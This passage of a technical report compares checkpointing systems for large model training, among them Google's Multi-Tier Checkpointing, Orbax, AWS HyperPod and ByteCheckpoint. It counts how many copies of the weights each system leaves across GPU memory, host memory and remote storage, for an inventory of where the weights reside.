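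Large TPU runs often don't need to copy anything. They train identical replicas of the model on several slices, which are groups of chips joined by fast links, so a machine in another slice already has the same shard. The Replicator pairs these machines and only checks that their data match.

MaxText's example is a model with 70 billion parameters on slices of 32 machines. The full checkpoint is 840 GB, or 26.25 GB per machine. If the run has two slices, the RAM disks hold two complete copies, but an intruder would still need 32 machines to assemble one, because each machine stores only its own shard. The reference run has no duplicate shards, so the Replicator would have to create them.

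When a model is so large that a machine has no room for a peer's shard, the customer can also tell the service to assume that the data are duplicated. Messer and Kakurin mention that dedicated machines can then handle the uploads, so an inventory of copies would have to include those machines too.

### Where a restart looks for data

When training restarts, the Replicators check the RAM disks and the bucket for the most recent complete checkpoint. By default they prefer copies inside the cluster. The training program reads only from its own machine's RAM disk. If the shard it needs isn't there, the Replicator copies it there from a peer, or from the bucket if no peer has it.

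An operator may want to restore an older checkpoint, for example because the latest ones are not trustworthy. To do this, the operator can put a file named `restore.version` in the job's backup folder, and the service will load the older backup it specifies, according to MaxText. This is one reason to keep more than the latest backup.

If the whole cluster lost power, the reference run would have to restart from the bucket. At a 30-minute backup interval, Wang and colleagues' formula gives an average loss of 8 + 15 + 8 = 31 minutes. The real loss would be slightly larger, because a snapshot can already be several minutes old when its upload begins.

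### How Orbax emergency checkpointing differs

Orbax, Google's checkpointing library for JAX, has an emergency checkpointing feature that uses the same kind of RAM disk, but MaxText's *Emergency checkpointing* describes only two tiers, local memory and the bucket. The training program writes the bucket checkpoints itself, so training has to stop while the state moves from the chips to host memory. In Multi-Tier Checkpointing, the upload starts from a copy already in host memory.

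MaxText does not describe copying shards between machines at save time, but it requires a run with more than one slice. If a machine fails, another slice with the same shard could presumably supply it. The reference run has only one slice, so it would probably have to restore from the bucket.

By default, the bucket receives a checkpoint only every 10,000 steps, which is 7.2 days in the reference run. A 60-day run would leave eight checkpoints in the bucket. Losing the whole cluster would therefore erase an average of 3.6 days of work. An optional setting also saves a checkpoint to the bucket when the provider warns that it is about to stop a machine, but sudden failures come without warning.

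An older edition of MaxText's *Emergency checkpointing* says that the customer has to name a bucket when setting up the service, but that emergency checkpointing writes its bucket checkpoints to the training job's own output folder instead. In Orbax's source code, the general checkpoint manager keeps every checkpoint unless the user sets a maximum, though the emergency version may have different defaults.

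Gaffney, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Orbax*, measured how fast the library saves to a Google bucket, without testing emergency or multi-tier checkpointing. They used A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory and compared Orbax with PyTorch's DCP. For Llama 3.1 405B on 64 GPUs, the median times were:

| Operation | PyTorch DCP | Orbax |
|---|---|---|
| Copy to host memory, while training waits | 7.9 s | 12.8 s |
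| Background write to the bucket | 595 s | 173 s |
| Load from the bucket | 170 s | 117 s |

These checkpoints can't have included the full training state of 4.9 TB, because the 64 GPUs have less than 2.6 TB of memory in total. If the test saved only 16-bit weights, Orbax wrote at about 4.7 GB/s, nearly twice the speed of the reference run's link. At that speed, a full checkpoint of the reference run would take a little over 4 minutes instead of 8.

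Loading gets slower when many replicas read the same checkpoint. Gaffney and colleagues simulated this for a 70-billion-parameter model on ordinary CPU machines. With 32 slices, loading took 231 seconds when every slice read from the bucket, and 47 seconds when one slice read it and sent the data to the others. The emergency version supports the second method, but the setting is off by default.

### Google's figures for the time saved

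Messer and Kakurin report that Multi-Tier Checkpointing raised productive training time by 6.59 percent in a job on 35,000 TPU v5p chips. They don't give the model, the number of failures or the method the job used before, so nobody outside Google can check the company's claim.

The gain is plausible. According to Messer and Kakurin, before this service GKE customers could save to the bucket only every 30 minutes and waited up to 30 minutes to load a checkpoint. If loading took the full 30 minutes, each failure would lose an average of 45 minutes, including 15 minutes of repeated work. A gain of 6.59 percent of a day is 95 minutes, or about two such failures. Very large clusters fail every few hours, so the gain over that baseline could have been larger.

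Messer and Kakurin also claim that saves take under five minutes and that restores on thousands of machines take under one minute, again without describing the test.

Google has a separate recipe for GPU customers, built on the NVIDIA Resiliency Extension. *Train AI for less* (Patil, 2025) describes its three tiers: local storage such as a solid-state drive, a peer's storage, and Cloud Storage. A customer who uses it could therefore have checkpoint files on drives as well as in the bucket.

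In an internal Google test with about five simulated interruptions a day, productive time rose from over 80 percent to over 90 percent. The test combined better checkpointing with automatic replacement of failed machines, so the gain cannot be attributed to checkpointing alone. The test's scale is unclear because Patil gives 1,024 machines in the text and 1,024 GPUs in a caption.

### Amazon's managed tiered checkpointing

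In September 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released managed tiered checkpointing for SageMaker HyperPod, a service that runs training clusters and replaces failed machines. AWS's launch notice, *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025), describes saving checkpoints frequently to CPU memory and periodically to S3.

The feature is off by default. Customers who turn it on can reserve between 20 and 100 percent of the cluster's memory for checkpoints, according to AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing*. In the reference run, 20 percent is 230 GB per machine, which across 16 machines is enough for three complete checkpoints.

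AWS's *Accelerate your model training with managed tiered checkpointing on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) estimates the room customers need at 8 bytes per parameter, 2 for the weight and 6 for Adam's data. The reference run saves 12 bytes per parameter, so customers who relied on this estimate for such a run would reserve a third too little.

The service works through PyTorch's DCP. The training program calls `async_save` as usual but passes it a storage writer from AWS's library:

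1. Training stops while the GPUs copy their state to host memory.
2. Training resumes, and the writer puts the data into the reserved memory, which a separate background program manages.
3. The service copies the data to adjacent machines over the cluster's fast network.
4. If the training program has marked this save for S3, the writer uploads it there too.

Host memory briefly holds both the staging copy from the first step and the copy in the reserved area. On a restart, the library reads from cluster memory first and falls back to S3 if that fails.

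AWS's examples, like PyTorch's, wait for one save to finish before starting another, and a save that includes S3 finishes only when the upload does. The reference run's upload would take about 8 minutes and its next save would start after 10, so training would not have to wait. If the run saved every five steps instead, training would stop for nearly 3 minutes to wait for each S3 upload. Google's service avoids this because the Replicator uploads independently of the training program.

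AWS claims that it tested the service on clusters of hundreds to more than 15,000 GPUs and that saves took seconds. It doesn't name the models, give checkpoint sizes or compare the service with another method. A few seconds is plausible for the memory tier, given how quickly the reference run could make its staging copy. No outside group is known to have tested either company's service. AWS also offers a way to recover without a saved checkpoint, which it announced in *Introducing checkpointless and elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*.

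### The settings that decide the count

Google documents the number of replicas better than Amazon does. AWS says its *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing* protects against the loss of one or several machines, but does not say how many replicas it keeps or how to change that number.

AWS is also vague about how long checkpoints stay in memory. *Amazon SageMaker Checkpointing Library* mentions configurable retention for the memory tier, but none of the five settings it lists controls how many versions remain. Those settings cover the job's name, the number of processes, the S3 folder, whether to save to S3, and the log.

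| Setting | Google Multi-Tier Checkpointing | Orbax emergency checkpointing | HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local save interval | customer sets it; examples use 10 or 20 steps | customer sets it; example uses 10 steps | customer sets it; examples use 10 steps |
| Bucket save interval | customer sets it; Google advises 30 minutes or more | 10,000 steps by default | customer sets it; AWS suggests 50 to 200 steps |
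| Versions kept in memory | not stated; older ones go once the newest is saved everywhere | not stated; RAM disk has room for two | not stated |
| Peer replicas | customer sets the number; sample has two | none described | not stated |
| Old bucket checkpoints | customer has to delete them | no rule described for this mode | no automatic deletion described |

Google says its service writes backups to the bucket and never changes or deletes them, so customers must manage retention themselves. Amazon's sample permissions allow the training job to delete files from S3, but AWS doesn't say that the library deletes them automatically.

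One Amazon example does limit the number of checkpoints, using Ray Train, a library for distributed training. The example, in AWS's *Tiered checkpointing*, sends every save to S3 as well as to memory, and Ray keeps only the latest three. If a customer leaves out that limit, Ray's *CheckpointConfig* keeps them all. The reference run, saving every 10 steps, would then leave 8,361 complete checkpoints in 60 days, or about 10 PB.

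### How long bucket backups stay

The table compares the recommended and default intervals for the reference run. The average time lost is for a failure that destroys every copy in the cluster's memory, and excludes the time to restart the machines. The last two columns assume the customer either deletes backups after a week or never deletes them.

| Bucket save interval | Average time lost | Backups kept for a week | Backups after 60 days, none deleted |
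|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 30 minutes | 31 minutes | 336 (404 TB) | 2,880 (3.5 PB) |
| Amazon, 50 steps | 42 minutes | 195 (235 TB) | 1,672 (2.0 PB) |
| Amazon, 100 steps | 68 minutes | 98 (118 TB) | 836 (1.0 PB) |
| Amazon, 200 steps | 2 hours | 49 (59 TB) | 418 (503 TB) |
| Orbax emergency, 10,000 steps | 3.6 days | 1 (1.2 TB) | 8 (9.6 TB) |

All three Amazon intervals come from AWS. Its setup guide uses 50 steps, its launch article recommends 100, and the library's documentation suggests 200 for models larger than 10 GB, which include the reference run's. A customer who copied the setup guide's example would therefore keep four times as many checkpoints as one who followed the library's advice.

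A rule that deletes checkpoints after seven days would be risky with Orbax's default interval. The next checkpoint arrives after 7.2 days, so the bucket would be empty for about four hours each time.

Customers can also thin out old backups gradually. Google's manual gives a sample schedule for the tool backup-warden that keeps 24 hourly backups, 7 daily ones, 5 weekly ones, and every monthly and yearly one. At the end of a 60-day run, this would leave at most about 40 backups, or 48 TB, including a few that stay permanently. But the sample command only lists the backups it would delete, so a customer who copied it without adding the option `--delete` would keep all 2,880.

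Google's *Boost Training Goodput* recommends continuous checkpointing in Orbax and MaxText instead of a preset interval, on the grounds that nobody can predict the best interval precisely. If each save started as soon as the last one finished, the reference run could write about 180 checkpoints a day over its 2.5 GB/s link, so automatic deletion would be even more important.

### The count for the reference run

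Both counts assume local saves every 10 steps, one replica of each shard, and two versions in memory when a new snapshot overlaps the old one. They also assume the machines exchange shards in pairs.

In Google's service, each machine has a 495 GB RAM disk, and a backup goes to the bucket every 30 minutes. Between saves, counting GPU memory, there are 339 complete copies of the weights if the customer keeps backups for a week, and 2,883 at the end of a 60-day run if the customer deletes none.

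| Tier | Machines | Share of state on each | Complete copies | Fewest machines for one copy | Residence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 | 16 | one step, 62 seconds |
| Host memory, staging copy | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 during a save; 0 between saves | 16 | probably seconds |
| Host memory, RAM disk | 16 | 1/8 (150 GB) | 2; up to 4 when versions overlap | 8 | about 10 minutes, or up to 18 during a backup; the last snapshot can outlast the job |
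| Cloud Storage | none in the cluster | the whole state (1.2 TB per checkpoint) | 336 if kept for a week; 2,880 if never deleted | none: the store has every shard | one week, or until the customer deletes it |

For Amazon, the customer reserves 30 percent of host memory, or 346 GB per machine, and saves to S3 every 100 steps. The reserved memory is enough for two versions of two shards, which need 300 GB. Between saves, there are 101 complete copies in total with weekly deletion and 839 without deletion. The memory row is less certain than Google's because AWS doesn't document the number of replicas or versions, but the reserved memory can't hold more than four complete checkpoints.

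| Tier | Machines | Share of state on each | Complete copies | Fewest machines for one copy | Residence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 | 16 | one step, 62 seconds |
| Host memory, staging copy | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 during a save; 0 between saves | 16 | seconds; probably about 8 minutes when the save goes to S3 |
| Host memory, reserved share | 16 | 1/8 (150 GB) | 2; up to 4 when versions overlap | 8 | about 10 minutes, if each save replaces the last |
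| S3 | none in the cluster | the whole state (1.2 TB per checkpoint) | 98 if kept for a week; 836 if never deleted | none: the store has every shard | one week, or until the customer deletes it |

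## ByteCheckpoint and the copies pulled from remote storage

Google's and Amazon's services read a backup from the bucket mainly when a cluster has lost the copies in its own memory. At the Chinese technology company ByteDance, other jobs routinely read checkpoints from remote storage to test a partly trained model or start the next stage of its training. Each of these jobs copies the weights to its own machines.

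Such jobs usually have fewer GPUs than the run that saved the checkpoint, so the saved shards don't match what each GPU needs. Resharding fits them to the new division of the work. ByteCheckpoint, ByteDance's production system, reshards a checkpoint while loading it, so it adds nothing to storage. ByteDance's earlier method wrote a new checkpoint each time.

### A format that does not depend on the number of GPUs

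Like PyTorch's DCP, on which it builds, ByteCheckpoint saves one global metadata file alongside the ranks' data files. For each shard, the metadata file records:

- the name of the full tensor
- where the shard starts within that tensor, and its size
- which file holds the shard, at which byte it begins and how many bytes it takes up

Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a tensor named `MLP_0`, which has 512 rows. The run that saved it used two-way tensor parallelism, so one file has rows 0–255 and another has rows 256–511. A new job with four-way tensor parallelism needs 128 rows on each GPU. The GPU that needs rows 128–255 finds in the metadata that they are the second half of the first shard and reads only those bytes.

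ZeRO complicates this because it flattens tensors into one long list of numbers before dividing them. If two GPUs share a tensor of three rows and two columns, each gets three numbers, or one and a half rows, which a single starting point and size can't describe. FSDP avoids the problem by gathering the full tensor from the GPUs before saving. ByteCheckpoint instead describes the three numbers as two rectangles, a full row and a single number. In Wan and colleagues' tests, this took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 4 to 6 seconds for gathering.

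### One save, from GPU to HDFS

ByteDance stores most checkpoints in the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which spreads files over many storage servers. ByteCheckpoint can also write to network-attached storage, local disks or memory. A save to HDFS goes as follows:

1. **Planning.** As in DCP, a coordinator assigns each shard to one rank, so storage receives it once.
2. **Copying.** Each GPU copies its assigned data to pinned host memory, and training continues.
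3. **Writing files.** Several processes serialize the data and write the files to `/dev/shm`, a RAM disk.
4. **Uploading.** Other threads upload each file to HDFS in several pieces at once. HDFS then joins the pieces by changing only its own records, without copying the data again.
5. **Checking.** The ranks confirm in the background that every part arrived.

Planning which GPU saves each shard matters most when data parallelism has left many copies of the weights on the GPUs. In one test, a 70-billion-parameter model ran on 2,400 GPUs with 75 data-parallel replicas. Other systems make the first replica's GPUs save all 140 GB of weights, so here 32 GPUs would save over 4 GB each. ByteCheckpoint assigns each shard to whichever GPU has the least to save so far, which spreads the weights over all 2,400 GPUs, at about 58 MB each.

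Planning took 62 seconds for a model with 405 billion parameters on 8,960 GPUs, so ByteCheckpoint makes the plan once and reuses it until the run restarts.

The second step alternates between two pools of pinned memory. ByteDance Seed's *Optimized by up to 529 times!* (2024), the company's own account of the system, explains that one pool can receive data from the GPU while the other still feeds the upload. This avoids the wait that a single buffer causes when saves follow each other closely, but it can keep more copies in memory. If each pool has room for a whole shard and nothing erases the data, the two pools hold the last two snapshots between saves. With a save every 500 steps, a snapshot in the reference run would stay in its pool for two intervals, or about 17 hours.

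The files in `/dev/shm` are another copy. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Wan and colleagues measured upload times of 6.7 seconds for one rank's model file and 2.3 seconds for its optimizer file, so the files are needed only briefly. Wan and colleagues don't say when ByteCheckpoint deletes the files. The reference run would need its files for about 8 minutes because its link to storage is much slower.

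### Old checkpoints move to slower disks

ByteDance keeps every checkpoint file to trace a model's history. New checkpoints go to solid-state drives, because evaluation jobs usually download them soon afterward. After that, hardly anyone reads them unless the training run shows a problem, such as a sudden rise in error. ByteDance moves a file to cheaper hard disks once it has gone unmodified for a set time, which Wan and colleagues don't specify.

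The file keeps the same path after the move, so programs can still open it, but a list of paths doesn't show which disks hold the weights. Someone who wanted to remove a checkpoint completely would have to consider both the hard disks and any data left on the drives it came from.

With a save every 500 steps and no deletion, the reference run's 167 checkpoints would take up about 200 TB after 60 days. ByteDance's HDFS can hold hundreds of petabytes, so the company has little need to delete them to free up space. HDFS can also store each block of a file on several servers, but Wan and colleagues don't say how many ByteDance uses. Each checkpoint in HDFS counts as one copy here.

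### Eight saved files for six GPUs

In the resharding example with layers A and B, eight GPUs saved eight checkpoint files, and the run now has to resume on six GPUs. The new layout no longer uses pipeline parallelism, so every GPU holds half of layer A and half of layer B, and each half is on three GPUs.

The 16-bit weights are simple, because the layers are still cut into the same halves. The optimizer data needs more work, since the part for each half used to be in two pieces and now has to be in three. Suppose that half of layer A has 600 parameters:

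| GPU in the new group | Parameters whose optimizer data it needs | Where it finds them |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1–200 | first saved file |
| Second | 201–400 | end of the first file and start of the second |
| Third | 401–600 | second saved file |

The same happens with layer B, whose pieces are in other files. The second GPU therefore reads parts of four of the eight files.

Wan and colleagues also show the same checkpoint being loaded for evaluation and for fine-tuning, in which a model learns from a smaller set of labelled examples. The number of copies in GPU memory depends on each job's layout.

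| Job | GPUs | Complete copies of the 16-bit weights | Fewest GPUs for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pre-training | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Resumed pre-training | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The evaluation job uses half as many GPUs as the original run but holds twice as many copies of the weights. Evaluation needs no optimizer data, so the whole model can fit on one GPU. Four GPUs can then test four copies in parallel.

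For this job, ByteCheckpoint downloads the data from HDFS only once. The GPUs divide the reading among themselves, then send each other what they have read over links that would otherwise be idle. A log of HDFS downloads would therefore show only one copy's worth of data, although four copies end up in GPU memory.

### Copies left by the earlier method

Before ByteCheckpoint, ByteDance's engineers wrote a separate script for each kind of resharding. Each script ran as its own job, which downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it for one layout and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint. The training or evaluation job could start only after the upload finished. The longest script had 3,193 lines, because each part of a model needed its own rules for each way of splitting it.

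This method added one stored copy for every new layout. If the reference run resumed on 15 machines after losing one, moved to 8 machines for fine-tuning and used 1 machine for evaluation, storage would hold the original snapshot and three rearranged copies of it. The machines that ran the scripts also held the weights temporarily.

The extra transfers also take time. Over the reference run's link, downloading 1.2 TB, uploading it again and loading it into the new job would take at least 24 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for a direct load. On ByteDance's platform, the separate jobs for resuming training averaged 31 minutes.

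*Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise between the two methods, built for DeepSpeed. It also writes a second checkpoint, but one that works with any layout. According to DeepSpeed, users save an ordinary checkpoint and then convert it in a separate step. The converter extracts fragments into individual files, then joins them into the complete 32-bit weights, momentum and variance for each parameter tensor, writing each to its own file. Storage may therefore briefly contain three versions of the weights.

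| Method | Extra stored copies for the three new layouts | Extra machines that hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate script for each layout | 3 | those that run the scripts |
| Universal Checkpointing | 1 | those that run the conversion |
| Resharding at load time | 0 | none |

These counts assume that nobody deletes the converted files. In Lian and colleagues' tests, converting and loading took only 1.14 to 1.37 times as long as an ordinary load. The tests used small clusters and kept the layout the same so that the two times could be compared. Lian and colleagues also checked that training continued properly under new layouts, and reported that training error differed by no more than 0.02. Their table has differences of up to 0.08, which is still only about 1 percent of the error. They attribute such differences to rounding.

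Mishra (2025), in the conference talk *Towards building flexible efficient and resilient training*, says most resharding is still done offline and needs hand-written scripts and human intervention.

### How much faster ByteCheckpoint is

Wan and colleagues compared ByteCheckpoint with two systems that also save in the background and reshard at load time. They used PyTorch's DCP as the baseline for a video model with 4 billion parameters, trained with FSDP on A100 GPUs. They used Megatron's own checkpointing component, described in NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package*, as the baseline for a text model with 70 billion parameters, trained with Megatron-LM on H800 GPUs. Neither baseline could write to HDFS, so they added HDFS support with the same settings as ByteCheckpoint's. Each run lasted 500 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

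| Model and GPUs | System | Training stops for | Save finishes in | Load, same layout | Load, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, 32 GPUs | PyTorch DCP | 16.3 s | 86.8 s | 50.1 s | 74.9 s |
| | ByteCheckpoint | 0.54 s | 27.5 s | 11.7 s | 16.0 s |
| 4 billion, 128 GPUs | PyTorch DCP | 61.4 s | 236.3 s | 105.7 s | 91.0 s |
| | ByteCheckpoint | 0.38 s | 23.7 s | 12.0 s | 13.6 s |
| 70 billion, 2,400 GPUs | Megatron | 4.7 s | 29.0 s | 69.9 s | 126.3 s |
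| | ByteCheckpoint | 0.39 s | 13.1 s | 49.5 s | 62.1 s |
| 70 billion, 4,800 GPUs | Megatron | 4.7 s | 76.2 s | 123.8 s | 64.6 s |
| | ByteCheckpoint | 0.36 s | 8.6 s | 64.4 s | 54.3 s |

The paper's main claims, drawn from these results, are that stops are 54.20 times shorter on average, saves are up to 9.96 times faster and loads are up to 8.80 times faster. The average for stops is the mean of four ratios, about 30, 162, 12 and 13. It is high largely because of the 162, which comes from a small video model for which DCP had to gather tensors from 128 GPUs. For the language model, stops were 12 to 13 times shorter and loads were at most twice as fast.

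The "529 times" in the title of ByteDance Seed's paper is also a best case, from an earlier test of a 10-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs, again with FSDP.

The comparison covers only weights and optimizer state, because neither baseline can reshard the data loader's position and buffered training text. When ByteCheckpoint restored these as well, moving the 70-billion-parameter run from 2,400 to 4,800 GPUs took 401 seconds instead of 62. Resuming training on a different number of GPUs can therefore take much longer than the table shows, but evaluation jobs don't need this data.

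ByteDance also used ByteCheckpoint for the 405-billion-parameter text model on 8,960 H800 GPUs. Each save stopped training for 0.59 seconds and finished in 51 seconds, and a load took 129 seconds. These results show that the system works at this scale, but not how much it improves performance, because there was no baseline. At 12 bytes per parameter, saving the checkpoint in 51 seconds requires about 95 GB/s, or 38 times the capacity of the reference run's link.

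### What ByteDance's six-month count shows

Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's platform needed resharding over six months, and separately measured how long the old scripts took.

| Reason for resharding | Cases in six months | Share | Average time of a separate job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming pre-training | 1,870 | 5% | 31 minutes |
| Moving to another training stage | 13,080 | 38% | 11 minutes |
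| Evaluation | 19,844 | 57% | 10 minutes |

Only one case in twenty was for continuing the same pre-training run. The rest were for jobs with a different purpose, usually on different machines. An inventory of only the training cluster and its storage would miss the copies these jobs make.

The 34,794 figure is a count of loads, not of stored copies of one model. It covers text, image and video models, and one stored checkpoint can be loaded many times. A six-month record of the platform lists 13,727 pre-training and 68,621 post-training jobs with Megatron-LM alone, so the loads were probably spread over many models.

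The total also doesn't give the number of copies that existed at any one moment. Wan and colleagues don't report how many GPUs each job used or how long it kept the weights. They counted only the cases in which the layout changed, so the total leaves out loads into an unchanged layout.

The old method would have added at most 34,794 checkpoints to storage across all models in six months. That limit assumes that every case needed its own script run and that nobody reused or deleted the results. At the average times in the table, the script runs would have taken about 6,600 hours in total. With load-time resharding, the number of stored copies depends only on how often the training jobs save.

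Some newer systems change the layout of a running job without using remote storage. *COPUS* (2026) keeps the state in host memory while the job rebuilds itself. *LiveR* (2026) sends the state between GPUs a few layers at a time, so no GPU ever holds the whole model. This saves restart time as well as the transfer to storage. *DynaTrain* (2026) found that restarting a job on just 32 GPUs took nearly 30 seconds before it loaded any checkpoint. But these methods help a run that continues on a new set of GPUs, which was the rarest case at ByteDance. An evaluation job on other machines still has to fetch a copy of the weights.

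### Copies on evaluation and post-training machines

A single machine with eight 40 GB GPUs could evaluate the reference run's model, since the 16-bit weights take up 200 GB and the GPUs have 320 GB of memory in total. That machine would hold all the weights, whereas stealing them from the training cluster's GPUs requires access to all 16 machines.

While the job loads, the same machine may hold a second copy in host memory. ByteCheckpoint downloads files to `/dev/shm`, converts them to tensors and copies the tensors to the GPUs. The usual FSDP set-up saves weights in 32-bit, so the reference run's evaluation machine would need at least 2.7 minutes to download 400 GB. It can skip the 800 GB of optimizer state because that is in separate files. As with other RAM disks, a crash during loading could leave the downloaded files behind.

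Load-time resharding can also make a machine load data it doesn't need. Gaffney and colleagues explain that this happens when the new shards don't line up with the blocks Orbax stored, so the software has to load some extra data and discard it. ByteCheckpoint reduces this extra loading by reading only part of a file, which HDFS allows.

ByteDance often runs several evaluations at once because it tests a model on different datasets and assigns GPUs to each. Three jobs on three machines would create three more complete copies, one on each machine. These copies last as long as the jobs, and evaluating the next checkpoint creates new ones.

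Post-training leaves more copies of the weights, because a fine-tuning job saves its own checkpoints. If the reference run's model were fine-tuned on 8 machines under FSDP, their GPUs would together hold one complete copy, with an eighth on each machine. Every save would add a complete set of slightly different weights to storage, and ByteDance's policy is to keep them all.

Users can also create copies that no training job needs. The open-source version that Wan and colleagues released in April 2025 includes a script that merges a checkpoint's shards and saves the weights in the safetensors format, which many other programs can load. The user chooses where to save the merged copy. Because it contains no optimizer state and is ready to run, it is the most convenient copy for an intruder.

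### The count for the reference run

The table assumes the reference run uses FSDP, since ByteCheckpoint does not support DeepSpeed. The run saves a checkpoint every 500 steps for 60 days and keeps them all. Each pinned memory pool has room for a whole shard, and ByteCheckpoint deletes the files in `/dev/shm` after each upload or load. One evaluation job runs on one extra machine of the same type, and each further job would add the last two rows again.

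| Tier | Machines | Share of state on each | Complete copies | Fewest machines for one copy | Residence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory, training | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 | 16 | one step, 62 seconds |
| Host memory, two pinned pools | 16 | 1/16 of each of two snapshots (150 GB) | 2 | 16 | two save intervals, about 17 hours |
| Host memory, files waiting for upload | 16 | 1/16 (75 GB) | 1 during a save; 0 between saves | 16 | about 8 minutes |
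| Remote storage (HDFS) | none in the cluster | the whole state (1.2 TB per checkpoint) | 167 by the end of the run | none: the store has every shard | indefinite; moves from solid-state drives to hard disks |
| Host memory, evaluation | 1 | all the 32-bit weights (400 GB) | up to 1 while loading | 1 | about 3 minutes |
| GPU memory, evaluation | 1 | all the 16-bit weights (200 GB) | 1 | 1 | until the evaluation ends |

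## Recovery from live replicas instead of saved checkpoints

ByteCheckpoint speeds up loading a saved checkpoint onto a different set of GPUs. A run can recover from many failures without a saved checkpoint, because another machine still has the state that the failed one lost. A replacement machine can copy that state and continue from the current training step. This lets the run save to remote storage less often, but it must always keep at least two complete copies of its state in memory.

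### When another machine has the same state

Suppose four machines train as two data-parallel replicas, so both replicas hold identical copies of the training state. Machines 1 and 2 each hold half of one copy, and machines 3 and 4 hold the matching halves of the other. If machine 1 fails, machine 3 can send its half to the replacement. If machines 1 and 3 both fail, the run has to load a saved checkpoint.

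Recovery from live replicas requires two copies of the optimizer state as well as the weights. Under ZeRO stage 1, every GPU has the 16-bit weights, but there is only one copy of the master weights and optimizer state, split across the GPUs. If one GPU fails, the others can't replace its share.

The reference run uses ZeRO stage 3 and has only one copy of its state, so it would have to change its layout to recover from live replicas. It could use hybrid sharding and split its machines into two groups of eight, so that each group holds the full state. Each machine would then hold 150 GB of the state instead of 75 GB.

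### Google's training of its first Gemini models

Google used this method to train its first Gemini models, which are unrelated to the Gemini checkpointing system. According to the Gemini Team's *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023), Google kept redundant copies of the model state in memory and recovered from an intact copy after hardware failures. Goodput, the share of elapsed time spent computing useful new steps, rose from 85 to 97 percent for the largest training job. In a 60-day run, that would reduce lost time from 9 days to less than 2.

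The Gemini Team compares recovery times with those of Google's earlier PaLM and PaLM 2 models, but doesn't say which job had the 85 percent figure. Google also kept spare chips ready to replace faulty ones, so the in-memory copies may not explain the whole gain.

Google has not published how many live copies of Gemini Ultra's weights existed during training. It trained the model in several data centres, on groups of 4,096 TPU chips called SuperPods. Google split the model within SuperPods and used data parallelism across them, so each SuperPod probably held at least one complete copy of the weights. That would put live copies in more than one data centre.

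The Gemini Team considered periodic checkpoints to storage too slow to maintain high goodput at this scale. Their report doesn't specify whether Google also saved checkpoints for other purposes.

### Two optimizer instances in HyperPod checkpointless training

Amazon has offered a similar method, called checkpointless training, for SageMaker HyperPod since December 2025. It is built on NVIDIA's NeMo framework and requires at least two "distributed optimizer instances". Each instance is a complete set of master weights and optimizer state, split across a group of GPUs.

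AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training* estimates that each extra instance takes about as much GPU memory as one checkpoint. In the reference run, that is 1.2 TB, or 9.4 GB per GPU. Training already fills most of the memory on the run's 40 GB GPUs, so an extra instance would require larger GPUs or smaller batches. The ready-made recipes for full training in AWS's *Checkpointless training in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* also use 16 machines, but with 80 GB H100 GPUs. The memory needed per GPU falls as a cluster grows. Across 2,304 GPUs, the same 1.2 TB would take about 0.5 GB on each.

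After a failure, recovery goes as follows:

1. The software detects the fault and stops communication between the training processes.
2. It checks that the healthy GPUs are all at the same step and still have every part of the state.
3. If the failure happened during the forward or backward pass, the run returns to the start of the current step. If the optimizer had already begun its update, the healthy replicas finish it first.
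4. The healthy GPUs send the missing state to the recovering ones, and training continues.

A replacement machine in the reference run would have to receive 150 GB, which takes about 3 seconds at 50 GB/s. As with Gemini, restarting the software would take much longer, so AWS uses in-process recovery. This keeps healthy processes running, with their state in GPU memory, and reruns only the necessary part of the training program.

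AWS also changed how processes find each other after a restart. Normally they all contact one central process, which can take tens of minutes on a large cluster. In AWS's version, each process works out its peers' addresses itself.

It is unclear how much of this applies when a machine breaks permanently. AWS's *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* describes replacing the faulty part with a spare while training continues, but the developer guide lists permanent hardware failure as a reason for a full job restart, along with the failure of several machines at once. A full restart would normally clear the live copies from GPU memory, so the run would have to load a checkpoint.

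### AWS's recovery tests

AWS reports recovery times for three clusters of H100 GPUs:

| GPUs | Job | Recovery from a checkpoint | Checkpointless recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B | 5 min 10 s | 50 s |
| 256 | Pre-training Llama 3 70B | 4 min 52 s | 47 s |
| 2,304 | Internal model, not named | 15 to 30 min | under 2 min |

In AWS's tests, recovery took 84 to 93 percent less time than ordinary recovery. AWS also sped up process start-up and cached training data in memory, so the tests don't show how much of the reduction came from the live replicas. AWS doesn't specify what kinds of failure it tested, or whether the times for ordinary recovery include repeating lost steps.

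In a separate check on 256 GPUs, the training error exactly matched an ordinary run's at every step. AWS reports goodput above 95 percent on clusters of more than 2,300 GPUs. It used the method to train its latest Nova models on tens of thousands of chips, but gives no recovery times for those runs.

If the reference run recovered as quickly as the 256-GPU test, it would lose about 47 seconds to a failure, plus an average of 31 seconds of repeated work. Gemini loses about 9 minutes after a software failure.

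### What checkpointless training still saves

Checkpointless training still needs a saved checkpoint to fall back on. If the healthy GPUs don't have all the state, or the transfer fails, the software loads a checkpoint from storage. AWS doesn't recommend a specific interval for these saves.

AWS's *Special considerations* lists checkpointless training and managed tiered checkpointing as currently incompatible, so customers have to choose between extra copies in GPU memory and extra copies in host memory. Those who choose checkpointless training need another tool, such as PyTorch's DCP, to write checkpoints to storage.

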